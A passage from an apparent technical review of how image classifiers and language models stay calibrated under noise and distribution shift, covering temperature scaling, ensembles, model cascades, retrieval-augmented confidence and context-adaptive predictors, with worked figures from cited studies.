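The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Merging the first two bins lowers it to 0.07, because the classifier is underconfident in one and overconfident in the other, so the two gaps partly cancel. Small bins can instead inflate the ECE by chance. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence, their measured accuracy will differ from 80% by about 3 points on average.

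A low ECE also doesn't make a classifier useful. If 1,000 classes are equally common, a classifier that ignores the picture and gives each class a probability of 0.1% has an ECE of zero. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, therefore also report the logarithmic loss and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both are lowest in expectation when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Because the ECE formula takes an absolute value, 8 points of overconfidence counts the same as 8 points of underconfidence.

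### One temperature for every noise level

Temperature scaling is the usual correction. It divides every score by one positive number $\tau$, the temperature. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the formula as

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(g_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^k\exp(g_j/\tau)}.$$

Developers choose the temperature $\tau$ that minimises the logarithmic loss on held-out labelled examples, without changing the network's weights. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

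Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and the test inputs come from the same distribution, but noise breaks this assumption. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, noise of variance 3 made the classifier's log-odds four times too large, so the right temperature was 4. For noise of variance $t$, the right temperature is $1+t$. The table shows the classifier's mean confidence at three temperatures.

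| Noise variance | Accuracy | Mean confidence, $\tau=1$ | Mean confidence, $\tau=2$ | Mean confidence, $\tau=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 74% | 64% |
| 1 | 76% | 86% | 76% | 66% |
| 3 | 69% | 88% | 80% | 69% |

Each temperature calibrates the classifier at exactly one noise level. At $\tau=2$, the classifier is about 10 points underconfident on clean inputs and about 10 points overconfident at the highest noise level. More clean held-out data would not help, because the best temperature for clean inputs would still be 1.

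Noise is often visible in a single image, so a classifier that stays fixed after training could still lower its confidence on noisier images by using a higher temperature for them. It can't do this if its developers fit a single temperature on clean images.

### Overconfidence in networks of the 2010s

Guo and colleagues drew attention to the problem by comparing two networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. In further tests, calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, and when training penalised large weights less.

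In their explanation, a network that already classifies nearly every training picture correctly can still lower its logarithmic loss by raising its confidence. Raising the probability of the true class from 90% to 99%, for example, cuts the loss on that picture from 0.105 to 0.010. Late in the ResNet's training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its calibration and its logarithmic loss on test pictures got worse. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, report the same pattern on clean data in a ResNet, a vision transformer and a fine-tuned language model. In all three, the ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy barely improved.

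Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 types of corruption at five severities. Accuracy fell and expected calibration error (ECE) rose as corruption became more severe. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under slight corruption. The ECE grew considerably with severity, but temperature scaling still helped compared with no correction.

Ensembles did best under strong corruption. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks that start training from different random weights. Suppose five networks each give 95% to one of two classes, but three choose "cat" and two choose "dog". The average for "cat" is then 59%. Networks should disagree more often on unfamiliar pictures, so averaging lowers confidence most where single networks tend to be overconfident. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit.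 Doubling the width of a single network didn't improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and strong corruption, so the benefit did not come from size alone. An ensemble doesn't adapt after training either, so some of the overconfidence must have come from how developers trained single networks rather than from the lack of adaptation.

### Why ReLU networks grow confident far from the data

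Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a common type, almost always become highly confident if the input moves far enough away. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,z)$, which is linear on either side of zero. A network built from ReLU units and linear layers therefore divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

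Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The path crosses only finitely many regions, so beyond some point it stays in one of them for good. There the score of class $k$ is

$$g_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_k^\top x+a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The difference between the scores of two classes is $\alpha(v_i-v_j)^\top x+(a_i-a_j)$, which grows in proportion to $\alpha$ unless $v_i^\top x$ and $v_j^\top x$ are exactly equal. The softmax then pushes the leading class towards 100%. With two classes and a lead of $2\alpha$, the confidence is 88% at $\alpha=1$ and above 99.99% at $\alpha=5$. Temperature scaling only delays this, since at $\tau=4$ the same confidence arrives at $\alpha=20$.

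*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that real images have bounded pixel values, which keeps the confidence from coming arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem also reveals little about a photograph with moderate grain, which may lie in quite different regions from a rescaled copy of a training picture. But it does show that the architecture alone doesn't make confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues propose training the network to be less confident on such inputs. Their method searches for the most confident input near an unfamiliar one and lowers the network's confidence there.

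### Newer networks that start out underconfident

Not all newer classifiers start out overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT and the Swin Transformer) with three from 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). They used 95 corrupted versions of the ImageNet test pictures (19 types of corruption at five severities). They also used two natural shifts, ImageNet-V2 (the remake) and ImageNet-A (7,500 unaltered pictures that researchers had selected because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them).

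On clean images, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. This conflicts with *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which, according to Hekler and colleagues, found that accuracy and calibration improved together. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were all underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied.

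Corruption made both groups less accurate, but it had opposite effects on their ECE. The older networks' ECE rose with severity, as in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, while the newer networks' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, ECE dropped by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On ImageNet-A, it rose sharply for the older networks and stayed about the same for the newer ones. However, ImageNet-A is an unfair test of ResNet-50, because its creators chose pictures that ResNet-50 misclassifies.

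The ECE falls because two errors cancel. In all six networks, corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy. This worsens calibration in a network that was already overconfident, but at first improves it in one that was underconfident. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence on clean images, so the errors no longer cancel. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect.

| | Clean accuracy | Clean confidence | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted confidence |
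|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before temperature scaling | 86% | 77% | 60% | 61% |
| After temperature scaling | 86% | 86% | 60% | 69% |

Scaling closes a gap of 9 points on clean pictures and widens the gap on corrupted ones from 1 point to 9.

Hekler and colleagues fitted the temperature on a tenth of the clean ImageNet validation images. This cut ConvNeXt's clean ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at corruption severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Three corrections more flexible than temperature scaling, also fitted on clean images, worsened EVA's calibration at those severities too. The corrections still helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but raised its ECE on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 and ViT improved on both of these natural shifts, because their confidence needed lowering both before and after the shift.

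A low ECE on corrupted images can therefore occur because the corruption happens to be just severe enough to cancel the network's initial underconfidence. A particular camera may do more or less damage than that. Still, after correction, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones even under severe shifts, so cancellation does not fully explain their advantage.

The pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four collections: 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays, 10,015 pictures of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four collections. Temperature scaling worked about as well on skin lesions as on ImageNet, but helped less on the other three collections. When they corrupted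 the skin pictures in 15 ways, ECE rose together with the error rate in all four networks.

Hekler and colleagues infer from this that the behaviour on ImageNet comes from training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data, and not from the architecture. The medical results support the claim about architecture better than the claim about training. ViT had also been pretrained on essentially the same large version of ImageNet as the newer networks, yet it behaved like the older group. Other parts of training may matter more. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network to assign the correct class a probability somewhat below 100%, which discourages high confidence. Hekler and colleagues did not vary these factors separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

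### Confidence that falls, but not far enough

Networks often become less confident on corrupted pictures. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured this drop in confidence and compared corruption with a shift that leaves pictures looking normal. To create that shift, they trained classifiers on broad categories, such as "dog", using only some of the subtypes in each. They then tested the classifiers on subtypes left out of training, such as other breeds, for which the correct answer was still "dog".

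A corruption that lowers accuracy more usually lowers confidence more, so corruptions and unseen subtypes have to be compared at equal accuracy loss. Su and colleagues applied the 15 standard corruptions to pictures of the familiar subtypes and interpolated between severities until each corruption reduced accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. They averaged over the corruptions that could be matched this way. All the classifiers in the table are ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch, and the figures are in percentage points.

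| Data | Accuracy lost, about | Confidence lost under corruption | Confidence lost on unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 30 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living things, 17 categories | 32 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Objects, 26 categories | 39 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| Species, 25 biological orders | 13 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | 28 | 17.3 | 9.9 |

Confidence fell nearly twice as far under corruption as it did on clear pictures of unfamiliar subjects, such as a new breed of dog. Blur and grain are visible in the picture, and the network's scores respond to them. The average for species is less certain than the others because only three of the 15 corruptions were mild enough to match the species shift.

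Confidence falls more on corrupted images than on unseen subtypes, but still less than it would need to for the classifier to stay calibrated, because accuracy falls further. On the 25 ImageNet categories, accuracy on familiar subtypes was 91.0% and mean confidence was 93.4%, a gap of about 2 points. Corruption that lowered accuracy to about 61% lowered confidence to about 75%, which widened the gap to 14 points. On unseen subtypes, confidence was 82.3% and the gap was nearly 22 points.

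Fitting the temperature on familiar subtypes reduced the ECE on unseen ones only from 21.7 to 17.8 points. Fitting it on the unseen subtypes closed most of the gap but required labels for them. With a network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ECE was 12.8 points higher on unseen subtypes than on familiar ones, compared with 19.2 points without pretraining. Confidence also responded to the two shifts in more similar proportions. The strong contrast between the shifts may therefore be partly due to training from scratch on broad labels.

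### Corrections that need no target data

Since corruption usually lowers confidence, low confidence can serve as a rough sign of corruption. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, replace the single temperature with

$$T(x)=a\,(1-q(x))+b,$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of clean held-out pictures on which the classifier was no more confident than on $x$. They fit the two positive numbers $a$ and $b$ on those clean pictures. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, for example, a picture in the lowest tenth of confidence gets a temperature of at least 2.8, and the most confident one gets a temperature of 1.

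They tested a vision transformer on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. The figures are ECE in percentage points.

| Severity | Uncorrected | One temperature | Quantile-adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 22.6 | 19.9 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 23.6 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 9.9 |

This is a large improvement for a correction that used no corrupted pictures. It even beat a competing method that used samples from the target and had an ECE of 15.6 at severity 5. But the single temperature may be an unusually weak baseline here. On clean pictures, it lowered this network's ECE only from 10.8 to 9.4, a far smaller gain than Hekler and colleagues saw with ConvNeXt.

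Chakraborty and colleagues credit the robustness to the use of ranks, which do not change when a shift rescales all the scores. But the method ranks each new picture against a fixed set of clean ones, so rescaling the new picture's score can change its rank. The robustness seems more likely to come from corrupted pictures landing among the low ranks, where the temperature is highest. If so, the method depends on corruption lowering confidence. In the Gaussian example, noise raises confidence, so the method would lower the temperature when it should raise it. A reading classified with 98% confidence in that example has a 98% chance of being classified correctly if it is clean and a 73% chance if it is noisy, so no rule based only on the confidence can give the right value for both.

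Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, change the training instead. They remove fine detail from some of the training pictures, on the theory that shifts mainly disturb fine detail and that networks become overconfident by relying on it. Used alone, this filter left networks poorly calibrated on clean pictures, with an ECE of 11.5 points on CIFAR-10. They therefore also compute a calibration loss on the unfiltered pictures. Let $g$ be the gradient of the main training loss and $c$ that of the calibration loss. If $g^\top c<0$, a step that lowers the main loss would raise the calibration loss, and they replace $g$ with

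$$g-\frac{g^\top c}{\|c\|^2}\,c.$$

This removes the part of the step that would harm calibration on clean images, at least for small steps. The table gives ECE in percentage points for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network.

| Test data | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, one temperature | Filtering and gradient correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23.5 | 17.2 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 41.2 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
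| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 25.8 | 36.2 | 12.4 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 12.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 |

Using a single temperature raised the ECE by about 10 points on Tiny-ImageNet-C, and by less for EVA. The new method lowered the ECE in all four cases. It also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 48.4% to 52.7%, and changed it by about a point or less on the other two synthetic tests.

The filter in Zhang and colleagues' method compresses small blocks of the image in the style of JPEG, and JPEG compression is one of the 15 corruptions in the three synthetic tests, so the gain on those tests is not entirely a gain on unseen corruptions. The result on tissue images is better evidence, because no one designed that shift. Mixup, an older technique that trains on blends of two pictures, had a slightly lower ECE than their method on Tiny-ImageNet-C, at 11.8 points. With a small vision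 transformer, the main loss they build on did slightly better without their additions on both CIFAR-10-C and the tissue images.

Both methods produce static predictors, and both remove much of the calibration error that remains after scaling with a single temperature. So a good part of the miscalibration on ordinary image corruptions can be repaired without data from the new environment. The remaining error still grows with the severity of the corruption.

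### Misrouted inputs in model cascades

Wrong confidence does further damage when a system acts on it. For example, a model cascade saves energy by giving each picture to a small network first. The system accepts the small network's answer if that network's confidence meets a threshold, and otherwise passes the picture to a larger, more accurate network.

The Gaussian classifier shows how noise disrupts this rule. With a threshold of 70%, the cascade passes 20% of clean inputs to the next classifier, and the small classifier is right on 90% of those it keeps. After noise of variance 3 is added, the cascade passes on only 15% of inputs, even though the small classifier's accuracy on the rest falls to 72%. With the correct log-odds, it would pass on 55%.

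Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested a cascade with this threshold. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the large network scored 94.1% and the cascade 92.2%, with about 60% of the large network's estimated emissions. Under the mildest noise, the large network still scored 84% and the small one 67%, so passing the right pictures to the large network would have helped a great deal. But routing quality, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is ideal, fell from 0.686 to 0.35 under noise.

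Mitra and colleagues estimate that poor routing kept the cascade from recovering about 19 points of accuracy. The exact figure is doubtful, because they also give the difference between 84% and 67% as 27 points instead of 17. The fall in routing quality still makes it clear that poor routing reduced accuracy.

Pictures that degraded gradually over 30 frames caused a less obvious failure. The cascade passed on 34% to 39% of them, compared with 50.5% of clean pictures, while its accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. Its answers also changed less often from frame to frame, so someone monitoring only output stability would have thought the system was working better.

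A higher temperature could make the small network pass more pictures on. It could not fully restore the routing, because the measure of routing quality depends on how the pictures are ordered by confidence, and with two classes a temperature never changes that order. With more classes it can, but the new order is not necessarily better. Su and colleagues found the same kind of damage on unseen subtypes, where confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

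On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both networks' accuracy to below 10%. Even perfect routing between them would have gained almost nothing, because the large network also misclassified most of the images.

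## Confidence of language models on noisy text, documents and images

An image classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top class. A language model has no single number of this kind. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The three main ways to estimate its confidence are to read the token probabilities, to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and to repeat the question and count how often the answers agree.

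Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

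### What each signal can miss

In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token "B" can serve directly as the confidence in answer B. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to an input $x$, one common measure is the mean

$$c=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

The mean token probability of an answer can be high even when one important token has a low probability. If nine tokens have a probability of 99% and the tenth, a date, has 30%, the mean is still 92%. Token probabilities also depend on wording, so a model can spread its probability over several phrasings of the same correct answer.

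Training affects these probabilities too. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, before and after instruction training. Accuracy rose, but the average ECE of the answer probabilities also rose, from 6 points to 19. It reached 22 points in the chat format that people normally use.

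A model can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage even when the company does not release token probabilities. But the model generates that percentage as text, and it can give the same one however likely it is to be right. The percentage can also depend on whether the answer is presented as the model's or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested models on identical answers presented both ways, and stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining.

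Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers misses errors that the model makes every time. Jawad and Caragea (2026) note in *CaliDist* that this method captures only the model's own randomness and often needs 10 to 40 runs for a stable estimate. They instead add misleading text to the prompt, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer, and measure how often the model changes its answer and how much its confidence shifts. Accuracy was often above 80% for answers that rarely changed, and it dropped sharply as changes became more frequent.

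Their method multiplies the original confidence by a factor, fitted on labelled examples, that depends on this stability. They report that it cut the average ECE from 23 to 7 points across six models and seven classification tasks. The factor is always below 1, so the method can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence.

### Retrieved passages that contradict the correct one

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Unhelpful passages are a form of input noise because they leave the true answer unchanged. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested the stated confidence of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 800 questions from each of three datasets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and StrategyQA) and 150 from a fourth, Bamboogle. When two standard search methods supplied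 passages from Wikipedia, the average ECE ranged from 41 to 58 points across models and search methods.

To find out why, they gave the models a passage containing the correct answer, either alone or with two others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages were irrelevant, were related to the question but didn't help answer it, or supported a wrong answer. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it, averaged over the four datasets and three positions for the correct passage. ECE is in percentage points.

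| Passages in the prompt | Llama, ECE | Llama, AUROC | DeepSeek, ECE | DeepSeek, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 9.3 | 0.68 | 10.8 | 0.65 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 16.3 | 0.55 | 12.1 | 0.61 |
| With two related passages | 14.2 | 0.58 | 13.1 | 0.60 |
| With two contradictory passages | 49.2 | 0.50 | 49.1 | 0.49 |

The DeepSeek model's ECE rose by only 1 to 2 points with irrelevant or related passages. This increase may be due to chance, since Liu and colleagues put the margin of error at 3.5 points for a dataset of 800 questions. The effect of contradictory passages is far too large to be due to chance.

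Liu and colleagues report that adding contradictory passages to the correct one left mean stated confidence about the same on Natural Questions and Bamboogle, but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 30 points in both models. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, as they describe it, accuracy must have fallen by roughly 30 points or more.

A model stays calibrated only if its confidence falls as far as its accuracy does. Suppose a model assigns 85% confidence to each answer and is right 85% of the time, and contradictory passages then reduce its accuracy to 50%. If its confidence stays at 85%, a user who accepts every answer with confidence above 80% will accept as many answers as before, and half of them will be wrong.

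The prompt often contains enough information to justify lower confidence. In one example, Llama was asked for the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons* and given three passages that named three different planets. A reader with no other knowledge should assign each planet a probability of about one third, but Llama chose a wrong one and stated 80% confidence.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 of its own responses, chosen because they followed three rules. The model should ignore irrelevant passages, and should rely on what it learned in training if the passages conflict or if none of them helps. Averaged over the four models and four datasets, ECE fell from 40.5 to 29.6 points. Putting the rules in the prompt without fine-tuning lowered it to 35.0, about half the reduction that fine-tuning achieved. With passages from real searches, fine-tuning reduced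 ECE by 15 to 19 points. It also lowered Llama's accuracy by about 5 points and raised that of the other three models slightly.

The fine-tuned models stay fixed in use, so some of the overconfidence came from their earlier training, not from a lack of adaptation. But an ECE of nearly 30 points is still very high.

### Stated and internal confidence on degraded photographs

A model's token probabilities can contain information about its errors that its stated confidence lacks. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, two models that give text answers to questions about pictures. The models had to choose the right name for a dish from four options. Ferdous used 100 food photographs, each in its original form and with six kinds of degradation at three severities, for a total of 3,800 predictions. Internal confidence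 here is the mean token probability defined above.

The table shows results for Qwen2-VL, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light, medium | 92% | 0.61 (0.43–0.79) | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) |
| Motion blur, strongest | 93% | 0.57 (0.50–0.75) | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) |
| Reduced resolution, strongest | 92% | 0.50 (0.30–0.70) | 0.95 (0.88–1.00) |
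| Glare, strongest | 87% | 0.69 (0.55–0.83) | 0.91 (0.80–0.98) |
| Low light, strongest | 22% | 0.68 (0.54–0.80) | 0.62 (0.48–0.75) |

Internal confidence is clearly better in the first three rows, although each row includes only seven or eight wrong answers. The clean photographs provide little evidence about this difference because the model got only one of them wrong. Mean stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition, which Ferdous notes may be partly due to the prompt. SmolVLM rarely stated a number, doing so for only one of five trial pictures with the best of three prompts. Its internal confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than Qwen2-VL's, and in several conditions no better than chance.

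Both stated and internal confidence failed as signals on the darkest pictures. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give, while its stated confidence fell by 3 points and its internal confidence by 6. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its internal confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before giving the model a picture.

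Temperature scaling worsened calibration on these dark pictures. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.5 on clean photographs, where the model's confidence was about 90% and its accuracy was 99%. This temperature doubles the log-odds, which raises a confidence of 90% to 99%. It reduced the ECE on clean photographs from 9.0 to 0.2 points, but on the dark pictures it raised confidence from 87% to 98% and ECE from 65.0 to 75.6 points.

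Fitting the temperature on dark pictures would not have solved the problem either. Dividing positive log-odds by any temperature leaves them positive, so a stated confidence of 87% can never fall below 50%, and the right value was 22%. The stated confidence was also nearly constant, so rescaling it cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

Both models have only about 2 billion parameters. Larger models have shown similar overconfidence, but the ones tested are older. Ferdous cites a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues that tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. ECE increased as noise, blur or compression became more severe, and models that declined to answer more often were better calibrated.

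Whether token probabilities or stated probabilities are better calibrated can depend on the dataset. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compared the two in Gemma4-8B, a Google chat model, on undamaged text. On e-SNLI, which asks whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, the probabilities of the answer tokens had an ECE of 28.6 points and the stated probabilities had one of 4.5. On HANS, a similar dataset in which the two sentences share many words whether or not the second follows, the ECE was 14.4 points for token probabilities and 37.8 for stated probabilities. The two ways of asking also produced different answers, and on both datasets the more accurate one was better calibrated.

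### Typing errors

Delaunay also tested typing errors, mainly on Tev1-0.8B, a small model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. Delaunay swapped or replaced letters in some of the longer words but left words such as "not" intact to keep the correct answer the same. The third dataset contains artificial emergency-room notes that the model sorts by urgency. Judging by the figures, each dataset appears to have 150 items. Changes are in percentage points.

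| Dataset | Words altered | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 10% | −6.7 | +0.8 (−3 to 6) |
| e-SNLI | 20% | −10.0 | +3.0 (−2 to 9) |
| HANS | 10% | −2.7 | +6.0 (1 to 10) |
| HANS | 20% | −13.3 | +6.9 (−1 to 15) |
| Emergency notes | 10% | −0.7 | −0.1 (−3 to 3) |
| Emergency notes | 20% | −1.3 | −1.1 (−3 to 4) |

The change in ECE is distinguishable from zero only for HANS with 10% of words altered. If typing errors had no effect and the six tests were independent, at least one interval would still exclude zero by chance about a quarter of the time. These results do not show that typing errors are harmless. For e-SNLI with 20% of words altered, the interval includes ECE increases of up to 9 points, and accuracy fell by 10 points.

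The model's calibration depended more on the kind of sentence than on the spelling. With no typing errors, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.7 points on e-SNLI and 21.3 on HANS, where it often treated shared words as evidence that the second sentence followed from the first. Four larger models of the same type, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, had an ECE of 3 to 9 points on HANS. When 20% of words had errors, three of them each changed between 5% and 8% of their answers on e-SNLI, compared with 17% for the small model.

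These models return a separate "confidence" field, which is easy to misread. In the four smaller models, it measures how concentrated the probabilities are, so probabilities of 89.6%, 6.1% and 4.3% give a confidence of 0.632. Delaunay therefore used the highest probability to measure calibration instead.

### Noise or difficulty?

Noise usually makes a question harder, and language models are overconfident on hard questions even when the input is clean. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, used a preregistered analysis to test the stated confidence of eleven models, most of them commercial and the newest from 2025. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions, all except the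 smallest were underconfident.

These datasets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test in which only difficulty varies. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, predicts the age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Official life tables give the correct probability. The models' average confidence that a prediction was within one year was 34.2%, while the correct probability was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, the models tended to be underconfident.

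This pattern, known as the hard-easy effect, arises when confidence falls too little as the task gets harder. Suppose a model's confidence is 40% plus half its accuracy. At 80% accuracy it is calibrated. At 95% its confidence is 87.5%, which is too low, and at 40% its confidence is 60%, which is too high. Noise that lowered accuracy from 95% to 40% would turn underconfidence into overconfidence. A harder set of clean questions that lowered accuracy as much would do the same.

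Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty on the lifespan test. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the achievable accuracy, and a slope of 1 means that it barely falls. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17 and an average ECE of 3.7 points, compared with 0.73 and 15.0 points for the six chat models. The difference suggests that results from older chat models may overstate the problem in newer reasoning models, although the test used only clean inputs.

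For Llama-3.1-8B, which Liu and colleagues also tested, the slope was 0.94. Given that slope, the model's confidence should stay steady under any change that makes the questions this much harder, so its steady confidence with contradictory passages is not evidence of a special effect of noise. However, Liu and colleagues found that adding irrelevant passages to the correct one raised the model's average confidence, whereas greater difficulty should leave it unchanged or lower it. The extra text therefore seems to have made the model more confident. A firmer test would compare noisy and clean questions that the model answers with equal accuracy, as Su and colleagues did for corrupted images and unseen subtypes.

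## When data from the new environment can improve a prediction

A static predictor handles each input separately, but inputs usually come with others from the same environment. A hospital produces thousands of scans on one machine, and a phone takes many pictures in the same dim room. Even without labels, these other inputs may show how noisy the sensor is or how common a symptom has become. An adaptive predictor $f(x,S)$ uses them as its context set $S$. It can beat every static predictor only if $S$ contains information about $x$'s label that $x$ itself does not.

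### Learning how the right classifier depends on the inputs

Gilles Blanchard and co-authors first proposed such predictors in 2011, and *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* gives the full account. Their motivating example is flow cytometry, which measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample. A pathologist uses these measurements to mark the cells of one type, such as lymphocytes. The measurements vary between patients, so the boundary separating that type from other cells varies too, but pathologists can draw it by looking at the new patient's unlabelled cells.

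The method treats each past patient as an environment and trains one function on all of them. To compare two cells $x_1$ and $x_2$ from patients whose samples are $P_1$ and $P_2$, it multiplies two measures of similarity:

$$k\big((P_1,x_1),(P_2,x_2)\big)=k_P(P_1,P_2)\,k_X(x_1,x_2).$$

A prediction therefore relies most on similar cells from patients whose whole samples are also similar. If $k_P$ is constant, the method ignores the environment and reduces to ordinary training on the pooled data. Newer methods are similar. In the review *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove that several ways of adapting to context amount to kernel regression on joint features of input and context when the features are fixed, the output layer is linear and the loss is squared error.

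Unlabelled inputs from a new environment are enough for the best possible prediction if the input distribution $p(x)$ determines $p(y\mid x)$ across environments. In an artificial test of this case, each environment's points filled an ellipse tilted up to 45 degrees from the vertical, and a point's label depended on which side of the long axis it lay. All the ellipses had the same centre, so the tilt could be inferred from the spread of the points but not from their average. The error of a method that used the unlabelled inputs fell with more environments and examples, while a single model trained on the pooled data did no better than guessing.

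The tilt has to be limited because half a turn leaves an ellipse unchanged but swaps its labels. If the ellipses could turn that far, unlabelled points would no longer determine the classes. In real flow cytometry data and in voice recordings used to score Parkinson's symptoms, the inputs only partly determine the right rule. The method still had lower error than pooling in nearly all the settings tested.

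### Two necessary conditions

Information theory makes "carries information about the label" precise. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any predictor of $Y$ can reach from $X$. The conditional mutual information

$$I(Y;S\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,S)$$

is the amount by which the context set lowers that loss for a predictor that already has $X$. It is zero exactly when $Y$ and $S$ are independent given $X$.

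In the earlier cough example, let the clinic be equally likely to be in a normal period or an outbreak. Half of coughing patients have the disease in a normal period, compared with 90% in an outbreak. A predictor given only whether the patient coughs can reach a logarithmic loss of 0.295. Adding the period as an input can lower the loss to 0.252, a reduction of 0.043. One patient's cough is weak evidence of an outbreak, but the proportion of patients coughing in the waiting room is strong evidence of which period the clinic is in, because 18% of patients cough in a normal period and 50% in an outbreak.

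Müller and colleagues show that a context set can help only if two conditions hold. Let $E$ be the environment.

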